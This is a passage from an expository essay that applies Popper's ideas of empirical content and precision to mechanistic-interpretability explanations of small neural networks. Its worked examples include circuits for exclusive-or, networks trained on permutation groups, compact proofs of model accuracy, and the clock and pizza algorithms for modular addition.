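where P(x | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data x. The formula leaves open how to weight the possible data. If we weight all 65,536 exclusive-or tables equally, any claim that excludes a table gets a score of minus infinity, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The best score would go to the claim that anything may happen. That can't be what they intended, since they describe precise explanations as making risky predictions that rule out other possibilities. Their description of Precision as conditional on the explanation being true suggests weighting each table by the probability that the explanation itself gives it.

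On that reading, Precision is easy to calculate if each claim assigns equal probability to every table it permits. The last column gives inf, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of content, assuming all tables have equal prior probability.

| Claim | Tables permitted | Precision (bits) | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-both claim | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Either-alone claim | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| One of those two, equally probable | 2 | −1 | 15 |
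| The network computes exclusive-or | 4,096 | −12 | 4 |
| Anything may happen | 65,536 | −16 | 0 |

Precision is always 16 bits below inf here, so the two measures give the same ranking. Like any single number, Precision also ranks the two researchers' claims as equal, whereas inclusion leaves them unranked.

Two hypotheses with the same content can differ in Precision if one makes some permitted results more probable than others. The two ticket machines described earlier exclude the same numbers, but one prints 1 to 50 equally often and the other prints 7 or 8 on 90% of its tickets. Popper would give the two hypotheses the same content, but their Precision is about −5.6 and −1.9 bits respectively. Precision therefore suits networks whose outputs are probabilities, such as language models, but someone has to supply the probabilities before it can be calculated.

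Ayonrinde and Jaburi split Precision into Power, which measures how well an explanation predicts each result separately, and Unification, which measures how much it gains by connecting them. For example, the third claim in the table predicts 10 results with certainty and gives even odds on each of the other six, so its Power is −6 bits. But under this claim, any one of those six results determines the other five, so its Precision is −1 bit and its Unification is the difference, 5 bits.

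Precision and content are not enough to identify a good explanation of a network, because a printout of every calculation the network performs gets a perfect score on both. Anyone with the weights can produce this printout. It excludes every result except the one that occurs, and it will pass every test. *Evaluating Explanations* calls it the straightforward explanation and rates it highly for precision, accuracy and falsifiability, but not for simplicity, because it is as complicated as the network itself. Popper didn't have to consider such a rival, because nobody can record every step of a physical system like the solar system. For networks, a preference for high content has to come with a limit on how long or complicated the explanation may be.

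## Small networks whose rival explanations can be listed

We know which algorithms the two tiny exclusive-or networks run because we built them. We don't automatically know this about a trained network, but if the network is small enough, a computer can test every candidate explanation of a chosen kind. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks of a few units and found that a single network usually had many perfect explanations.

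Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term to ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. Such explanations are non-identifiable if several different ones meet the same criteria equally well.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

The networks learned Boolean functions, which turn a few 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. An explanation had to name a sequence of logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and say where in the network each gate is. Researchers can look for such an explanation in two orders:

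- **Circuit first.** They find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then interpret its units as logic gates. The circuit must make no errors, and the interpretation must match the circuit's calculations consistently.
- **Algorithm first.** They write down an algorithm, then look for groups of units that carry its steps. The mapping from steps to units must pass every interchange intervention.

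In one network trained on exclusive-or, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search considered only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are mappings with no unnecessary units.

Wider networks had more explanations. As the number of units per layer rose from 2 to 5, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Even among the narrowest networks, at least half had 8 or more explanations. The counts fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, perhaps because it had fewer units to spare, but the ambiguity remained. Changing the length of training or adding noise did not remove it either.

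This also happens beyond toy problems. Méloux and colleagues searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits that passed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found separate groups of neurons that could each change a model's answer.

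The lists were complete only within limits the researchers chose. They admitted only explanations made of logic gates, which left out explanations in terms of addition and subtraction, for example. The 159 mappings came from two algorithms, and testing more algorithms could only have added to them. In the digit classifier, the search covered only part of the network. A finite list also requires a finite set of possible mappings, which rules out the flexible maps Sutter and colleagues studied. If anything, these limits make the counts too low, so they don't weaken the conclusion that explanations are often not unique.

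The circuit test is also easy to pass by chance. An exclusive-or circuit has only four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. If circuits gave answers at random, about one in 16 would get all four right. The number of possible circuits roughly doubles with each connection added to the network, so even a test that eliminates 15 out of 16 can leave thousands.

### Explanations that forbid the same results

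Some of these explanations differ only in wording. In the sum network from the previous section, the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the A + B unit the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the A + B − 1 unit the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. One researcher might count any positive value as "true" and say that the A + B unit carries "A or B". Another might count zero as "true" and say that it carries "neither A nor B". Under the same two conventions, the A + B − 1 unit carries "both A and B" or "not both".

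This gives four interpretations of one circuit, each consistent if we adjust the final gate to match. All four forbid the same results, so no experiment on the network could separate them. If we set the A + B unit to its value for 00, "A or B" becomes false and "neither A nor B" becomes true, so both researchers predict the same output. In a circuit with six hidden units, reversing the labels independently would give 2⁶ = 64 interpretations with the same content, so a list of hundreds of interpretations may contain far fewer real alternatives.

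The consistency test does eliminate some interpretations. A third researcher might count only the value 2 as "true" and say that the A + B unit represents "A and B". Both hidden units would then be labeled "false" for inputs 00 and 10, but the network outputs 0 for 00 and 1 for 10. No logic gate can turn the same labels into different outputs, so this interpretation fails.

Two mappings can also contain the same algorithm steps but place them in different units. Suppose a unit in one layer carries "not both" and a unit in the next layer copies it. Replacing either unit's value with its value from another input has the same effect on the output, so a mapping that places "not both" in the first unit and one that places it in the copy both score 100%. Both are right, because the value passes through both units. They would conflict only if someone claimed that the output depends on the earlier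 unit directly, rather than through the copy. We could test this by replacing the earlier unit's value while holding the copy at its original value. If the output never changed, the claim would be false.

Claims about different algorithms conflict more sharply when they concern the same units. The not-both and either-alone claims disagree about 6 of the 16 possible swaps, so both can score 100% on a network only if different groups of units carry the two algorithms' steps.

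The claims about the 85 circuits can all be true, because each rules out results of a different experiment. The claim "this circuit computes exclusive-or when we remove everything else" rules out certain results of removing everything outside that circuit. The claims become rivals only if each researcher adds that the rest of the network plays no part.

A complete list of explanations removes the worry about unconceived alternatives, but it doesn't settle which explanation is best. Only tests that some of the explanations fail can shorten the list, and all of these have passed. Inclusion ties explanations that differ only in wording, and it can't rank those that forbid results of different experiments. As with the planets and the swans, it ranks the conjunction of all the compatible explanations above each of them, but a conjunction of 85 circuit descriptions is closer to a record of experiments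 than to an explanation.

### Choosing the sparsest circuit

Researchers often prefer the circuit with the fewest parts because it is easier to understand. For the exclusive-or network, this would leave most of the ambiguity unresolved, because several circuits may tie for the fewest parts and each circuit had hundreds of interpretations on average.

It is also unclear what "sparsest" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two inputs, A and B, and six components:

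- c1 carries B.
- c2 and c3 each carry A.
- c4 and c5 each carry the exclusive-or of A and B.
- c6 is always 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. c2 and c3 cancel out, as do c4 and c5, so the output always equals B.

Six components have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and 16 of these circuits are perfect, meaning that they also output B for every input. A circuit with c1 is perfect if it has both or neither of c2 and c3, and both or neither of c4 and c5, which allows four combinations. A circuit without c1 is perfect if it has exactly one of c2 and c3 and exactly one of c4 and c5, which allows four more. Each of these eight combinations can include or omit c6, for a total of 16. The table gives an example of each kind of minimality.

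| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | c1, c2, c3, c4, c5 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | c2, c4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | c1 |

A program that starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time will delete c6 and then stop, because removing any other single component gives wrong answers. It will return a circuit of five components, though c1 alone is enough. Checking every combination would find c1, but this quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) doesn't require circuits to be minimal, because finding minimal ones is intractable.

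Suppose we find that c1 is the smallest circuit. We could test it by replacing every other component's value with its value for a different input. The output would not change, because c2 to c6 always cancel out. But the other 15 circuits also pass this test. Each circuit outputs B, and so does the whole network, so the components outside the circuit must always cancel out.

We get a different result if we replace one component at a time. Changing c2 alone always changes the output, which contradicts the claim that c1 alone determines it. Only the whole network and the circuit that omits c6 survive this test, out of 16 circuits. We could separate those two only by setting c6 to 1, which no input ever does. Whether that experiment should count depends on whether the outcome space includes artificial states of the network.

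So the test that replaces single components favours the largest circuits, while the preference for sparsity favours the smallest. Which components affect the behaviour is a different question from which are enough to produce it. Five components affect it, but c1 alone is enough, so someone who says only "c1 is the circuit" hasn't made clear which results they exclude.

### How far further tests can go

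A 2026 series of blog posts called "Which Circuit is it?" repeated the circuit search on small networks trained on logic gates, then tried to distinguish the perfect circuits with further tests. For exclusive-or, many of the perfect circuits did not contain one another, and some had the same number of connections in different places, so they could not be ranked by sparsity.

The first tests in the series used only inputs and outputs. One added noise to the inputs, and another used inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, where the correct answer is still 1. The two leading circuits had slightly different raw scores, but neither test clearly showed which circuit was better.

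When the network had trained with almost no noise, the tests separated the circuits more but ranked them differently. One circuit withstood noise better, and another did better on distant inputs. Some circuits gave more correct answers under noise than the full network did. This makes them less faithful explanations of the network, because a faithful circuit would reproduce the network's errors.

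More input-output tests add content to the claim that a circuit matches the network, because each new input could reveal a mismatch. But they can't distinguish between circuits that give the same output for every input.

Changing activations inside the two leading circuits slightly favoured one of them when the new values were ones the units take on ordinary inputs. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the units' activation function flattens out and hides any differences. Changing units outside the circuits had little effect at ordinary values, but at extreme values it changed the network's behaviour so much that both circuits failed.

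The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, gives a clearer result. It divides the network into the circuit and everything else, and swaps each part between two inputs. Swapping the circuit's own units left several circuits tied with perfect scores. Swapping the units outside the circuit was more informative. It tested whether those units could restore the original answer without the circuit, and whether replacing them would destroy that answer. The circuit that had come out slightly ahead before scored highest on both tests.

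That settled which units to include but not which connections between them. Versions of the winning circuit with different connections all had the same scores, even though some were not contained in one another. A claim about which connections matter therefore excluded nothing extra under these tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and proposes looking at the network's weights. Another option would be to change the value one unit sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. A circuit that omits that connection as irrelevant rules out any effect of this change on the answer.

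### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. On this view, it doesn't matter if 16 circuits fit equally well, as long as the one we use works. But they think non-identifiability is a problem if explanations are supposed to give us understanding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got data that seemed to show a response. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. It recommends that researchers state which questions they need the stand-in to answer and how they will measure its errors, and then compare it with alternatives, such as an explanation of the same network with random weights.

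The toy network with six components shows when this is enough. If we want to control the output by swapping a whole circuit between inputs, any of the 16 circuits will do. But suppose an engineer believes the explanation that c1 alone produces the output, and deletes c2 to save memory. The output becomes the exclusive-or of A and B, which is wrong whenever A is 1. The explanation had passed every test that swapped whole circuits, but the engineer used it to predict the effect of deleting a component, which those tests didn't check.

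Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but a magnet separates them. Experiments on a network likewise narrow the possibilities to a class of explanations that agree on everything tried so far. For practical purposes, several explanations can remain as long as they agree about whatever we plan to do next. The pragmatic view is therefore riskier the less a use resembles the tests, and people may most want an explanation to guide them in new situations.

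Another response is to demand stricter causal tests. Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a continuous region, not just for a sample. In their experiments on image classifiers, very small changes to the input could break circuits checked only on samples. A claim about a whole region rules out more, so fewer circuits should survive. They also propose a test that replaces everything outside the circuit with any values the network could produce there for a single input. All 16 circuits in the toy network would pass this test on 0s and 1s, since the outside components always cancel out. A stricter test helps only if the remaining explanations predict different results. Tests that match a network to an algorithm also need a limit on how flexible the alignment map can be, because of the theorem Sutter and colleagues proved.

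Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, think that researchers should also state their assumptions when they infer a cause from a test score. For example, someone who patches activations may assume that no parallel circuit affects the result. Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in the ten mechanistic interpretability papers they examined. Eight of the papers at least partly substituted a good score for an argument that the proposed mechanism was the real cause. The sample was small and not random. But the six components show why the assumption about parallel circuits matters, because c1 gets a perfect score while c2 and c4 form a second circuit that does the same job.

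*Evaluating Explanations* makes a third proposal, which is to judge explanations by several criteria at once, and holds that no list of criteria can be complete. Using more criteria will often eliminate more candidates. But unless we decide how to weigh them, they rank one explanation above another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Those two tests therefore don't rank the circuit that withstood noise against the circuit that did well on distant inputs, just as precision and universality don't rank two laws about orbits when one is more precise and the other more universal.

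If several explanations remain after all this, we can report them all. If they are compatible, we can assert them together, and the combined claim forbids every result that any of them forbids. If they contradict each other, we can say only that one of them is true, which forbids only the results that they all forbid.

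## Rival explanations of networks trained on group arithmetic

Two research teams reverse-engineered the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and disagreed about its algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence that it does, apart from one trivial case. Unlike the exclusive-or networks, these are too large for anyone to list every candidate explanation, but researchers can still read every weight and try every input.

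### The task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. The rule must be associative, one member must change nothing, and every member must have a partner that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, called permutations, form a group. One of them leaves every book in place, and doing one rearrangement after another always amounts to a single rearrangement.

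The network receives two permutations and has to output the one that results from doing both in order. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. In its single hidden layer of 128 units, each unit adds a number that depends on one permutation to a number that depends on the other, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then scores each of the 120 possible answers and picks the highest. Early in training it memorises the pairs it has seen. Much later it starts to answer new pairs correctly, so by then it must be doing more than looking up stored answers.

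### The matrix explanation

We can represent each permutation by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful version, the sign representation, has one number per permutation, which is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. The standard representation gives each permutation its own 4 × 4 matrix.

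According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs, *a* and *b*.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined permutation *ab*.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is the score for *c*.

In the standard representation, the trace is the number of books left in place, minus one. If *c* is right, undoing it puts all five books back, so the trace is 4, its highest value. A wrong answer gives at most 2, because a permutation that moves any book moves at least two.

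*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem that this algorithm gives the right answers from the empirical finding that trained networks use it. The theorem alone does not exclude anything about any network.

To test their empirical claim, Chughtai and colleagues examined one network closely. The traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores, and the matrix entries of the same two representations accounted for almost all of the variation in the weights that encode the inputs. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the matrix of *ab* in the standard representation, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing. They found similar evidence in networks trained on seven groups, though the representations the networks used varied between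 training runs.

The explanation was weakest at its second step. The matrix of *ab* accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the units that used the standard representation, and most of the rest depended on *a* or *b* alone. The explanation also did not specify how units that only add and set negative sums to zero could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

### The coset explanation

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the book in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, a set of the same size. For example, the 24 permutations that move the book in place 1 to place 5 form a coset. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pair of starting and final places.

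Stander and colleagues argued that each unit tests whether *ab* belongs to a particular coset. The unit in the table, whose values come from their example, tests whether the book that starts in place 1 ends up in place 5.

| Place *k* | Added if the first permutation moves the book from 1 to *k* | Added if the second permutation moves a book from *k* to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
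| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when our book reaches place 5. Suppose the first permutation moves our book to place 2. If the second moves it from there to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second instead moves the book in place 4 to place 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and our book ends up elsewhere.

A negative sum also means that the book missed place 5, but the unit turns it into zero. The network can recover this information with a second unit whose signs are all reversed. When either unit is active, it lowers the scores of the 24 answers that would put the book in place 5. With such units for all 25 cosets, the network can identify the right answer by elimination.

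To test this, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. For each unit, they searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets best matched the unit's behaviour. More than 99.2% of the units matched some subgroup at least partly, and most of those matched almost perfectly. Removing the units that matched no subgroup left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

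The coset explanation can also account for the scores that supported the matrix explanation. The number of the 25 cosets that contain both *ab* and *c* equals the number of books that *ab* and *c* move to the same place. The trace in the standard representation is that number minus one. So a network that counted shared cosets would produce the same scores as one that multiplied matrices, apart from a constant.

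### What each explanation forbids

| Observation | Forbidden by the matrix explanation | Forbidden by the coset explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Scores that are not weighted sums of traces | Scores that do not rise with the number of shared cosets |
| Input weights | Patterns not built from the entries of the matrices | Different values for two permutations in the same coset |
| Hidden activations | No trace of the matrix of *ab* | Units that respond alike whether or not *ab* is in their coset |
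| Removing parts | Harm from removing anything except the matrix of *ab* | Harm from removing units that match no coset |

The two claims about input weights can both be true, but they are non-comparable, because each allows weights that the other excludes. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 satisfy both claims. Adding 1 to each gives 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, which still satisfy the coset claim, since permutations in the same coset still get the same value. But they violate the matrix claim, because any pattern built from the entries of the standard matrices averages zero over the 120 permutations. A unit whose input was the trace itself would satisfy the matrix claim but violate the coset claim, because the trace reaches its highest value for only one permutation.

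The explanations contradict each other about the hidden layer. The matrix explanation requires this layer to multiply matrices, but Stander and colleagues found no sign of this except in the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also found that the output weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for units that shared only a family of closely related subgroups, even though such units often used the same representation. The matrix explanation does not account for this difference.

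Stander and colleagues then ran several interventions, and the results matched the coset explanation's predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 53. These remainders also form a group, but because 53 is prime, its only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0. The coset explanation therefore can't be true of these networks.

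| Intervention | Accuracy, five-item permutations | Accuracy, remainders after division by 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Keep negative sums as positive values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
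| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. The experiments could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them supports it only weakly, because a network that uses a different algorithm passes them too. Stander and colleagues had thought it especially telling that the network's error fell when they turned negative sums into positive values instead of zero, which the matrix explanation did not predict. But Wu and colleagues found the same improvement in the networks without cosets.

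### Combining the two

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and found that all of them had both the property Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and the one Stander and colleagues had noticed. They proved that a unit's input weights have both properties exactly when the weights take a particular geometric form.

For permutations of four items, we can picture this with a tetrahedron. Each matrix of the standard representation turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners land on corners. For five items, the figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Measuring how far each corner lies along a chosen direction gives five numbers that add up to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The permutation determines which of these numbers is the unit's input.

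This claim about input weights excludes both the shifted values and the trace, so it ranks above both earlier claims by inclusion. It entails them unchanged, so neither needs a counterpart, whereas Galileo's law needed one in Newton's theory.

Wu and colleagues also explained how the units work together, which both predecessors had left open. In the standard circuit:

- Every unit uses the same five values.
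- Each of the 25 pairs of a starting place and a final place has its own unit, and all pairs have equal strength. (In practice, several units often share a pair.)
- Each unit's output weights depend on its input weights in a fixed way.

We can now prove that the right answer gets the highest score. Each candidate answer assigns the five books to five final places, and it loses points whenever any of the five corresponding units is active. For the right answer, all five sums are zero, so it loses nothing. For a wrong answer, at least one sum is not zero. The five sums still add up to zero, because each of the five values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one sum must therefore be positive, so its unit is active and the wrong answer loses points. If each unit had its own values, as the coset explanation allows, all the sums for a wrong answer could be negative,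 and the network would need the sign-reversed units to lower that answer's score.

The corner explanation also accounts for an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learned one of this group's two 4 × 4 matrix representations much more often than the other. The more common one needs a figure with only 5 corners, and so at least 5² = 25 units. The other needs 10 corners and so at least 100 units, which is most of the hidden layer.

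### Turning an explanation into a proof

To score the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, with weights close to those of the real one.
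2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. Compare the two sets of weights and calculate the most that the remaining differences could reduce this margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right, so their share of all inputs is its guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the right answer scores 10 points above every other answer in the idealised network. If the differences between the idealised and real networks could reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the right answer also scores highest in the real one. If they could reduce it by 12, the real network may still be right, but there is no guarantee. A false explanation can produce a low guarantee but not a false one, because the third step uses the real weights.

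The researchers judge an explanation by the accuracy it guarantees for the network and by how much computation the proof takes. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if its proof takes less computation than that.

Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that a network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Trying all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof based on part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took 2²¹ but guaranteed only 70.2%, because the networks do not follow the explanation exactly. Among proofs of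 equal length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

For the permutation networks, the idealised network has a useful symmetry. Changing the two inputs only changes which answer gets which score, so a single run gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues reported these averages:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
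| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Corner explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Corner explanation, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% |

The proofs from the corner explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The coset explanation failed on every network because, although its idealised networks favoured the right answer, the possible errors were much larger than the margins. Wu and colleagues gave no separate figure for the matrix explanation. They reported that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, and noted that the matrix explanation treats the hidden layer's calculation as a black box.

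The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that did not fit the explanation's rules. In some, the units did not all use the same direction and so did not share the same five values. In others, some pairs of corners had no unit. The explanation did worse on another group, the even permutations of five items, where 78% of the networks did not fit the rules.

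### What the guarantee measures

A guarantee has to hold for the worst network that the explanation permits. If the explanation leaves a weight open, the proof must assume the least favourable value, so an explanation with little empirical content gets a low guarantee. A precise explanation also gets a low guarantee if it is false, because the idealised network is then far from the real one. Like Selten's score, the guarantee depends on both how much the explanation excludes and how well it fits, so we can't tell from a result of 0% whether the explanation was too vague or false.

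The amount of work a proof takes shows whether an explanation simplifies the network, which content and Precision don't measure. A printout of the network's every calculation scores perfectly on both, but a proof based on it saves no work. *Evaluating Explanations*, whose second author also worked on the permutation study, praises compact proofs for testing accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues also proposed a measure closer to content. They counted the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation's structural assumptions were true. Without any explanation, we need 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The two proofs described above reduced this to about 2¹⁴ and 2¹³. The measure resembles Popper's counting of free parameters and presumably has the same weakness, since one flexible number can replace many.

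A low guarantee may also be due to the proof. When finding the worst case for a sum of two terms, Gross and colleagues first moved the average of one term into the other. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, though the explanation and the amount of computation were about the same. Wu and colleagues likewise conceded that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been too harsh. Their guarantee of 0% therefore does not refute the coset explanation, which is partly true of every network they examined.

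Worst-case assumptions also overestimate the error more as calculations get longer. If we simplify three matrices slightly and then multiply them, the errors usually partly cancel, but unless we can explain why, the proof has to assume that they all add up. Gross and colleagues found that this made the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, even in a network with one layer. Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes as another obstacle.

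Even a perfect guarantee covers only accuracy on ordinary inputs, not how confident the network is or what happens when someone sets a unit by hand. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the confidence too, without a useful result. The guarantee also depends on the idealised network, not on how it is described, so a researcher who describes the network in terms of matrices will get the same guarantee as one who describes it in terms of cosets.

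### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and showed that similar networks often use a different one, which they named the pizza algorithm.

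The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, whose sum wraps around to 4. The sum of 7 and 9 also wraps around to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can read the sum from the line. In effect, it cuts the disc into slices and assigns two opposite slices to each answer.

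The trouble comes when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint is then the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. On a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle *w* apart, the score for answer *c* is:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The table shows the score of the right answer for four pairs on a 12-hour dial.

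| Inputs | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right answer's score must depend on the distance between the inputs under the pizza algorithm, but cannot under the clock algorithm. In practice, a pizza network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

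Zhong and colleagues tested these conflicting predictions with a measure called distance irrelevance. It is the spread of the correct answers' scores among input pairs the same distance apart, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance accounts for nearly all the variation in those scores, as the pizza algorithm predicts. A transformer without working attention had a value of 0.17, and an ordinary one had a value of 0.85.

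Their other measurement compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input's position. The responses should match under the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the two positions, but generally not under the clock algorithm, which multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. The similarity was 99.37% for the first network and 33.36% for the second. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a false explanation can fit the data well when it shares most of its formula with the true one.

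Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks may use both, with different circles for each. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, so a list of hypotheses with only the clock and the pizza would have left out most of them. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

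### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the two cosets share just one number.

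This works because 91 = 7 × 13. Zhong and colleagues' networks used a dial of 59 numbers, which has no such cosets because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers separated by equal steps around the dial. On a 12-hour dial, a unit whose response rises and falls once around the circle might be active for 10, 11, 12, 1 and 2. A unit whose response rises and falls five times might be active for 2, 7, 12, 5 and 10, each five hours after the last. If both units are active, the answer must be 10, 12 or 2, and further units can narrow it down.

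This common account excludes less about the internal steps of any one network than the clock or the pizza explanation does. It permits both algorithms, so it is equally compatible with a distance irrelevance of 0.17 or 0.85, though each value counts against one of the older explanations.

But the common account covers more networks, including ones with up to four layers, and it makes a prediction that neither the clock nor the pizza account makes. It predicts that the number of different frequencies in a network grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. A unit's frequency is the number of times its response rises and falls around the dial. McCracken and colleagues proved a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. For at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of the highest possible score, the formula gives 4 frequencies for a dial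 of 59, 6 for 590 and 8 for 5,900. When they trained networks on dials of many sizes, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well.

The common account is broader and the pizza explanation is more precise, so the two are non-comparable. There is no need to choose between them, because the claim that a network follows the common algorithm by the pizza route excludes everything that either explanation excludes about that network.

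The common account is less precise than it may seem, because McCracken and colleagues' definition sets no useful limit on the length of an approximate coset, which may cover the whole dial. Most of the account's empirical content comes from the further claim that each unit in the first layer responds as a simple wave. That claim was risky, and it held up well. In networks without attention, the researchers could replace the units in every layer with sums of such waves and keep 100% accuracy. In deeper transformers, they had to allow a second kind of wave after the first layer, which made the claim easier to satisfy.

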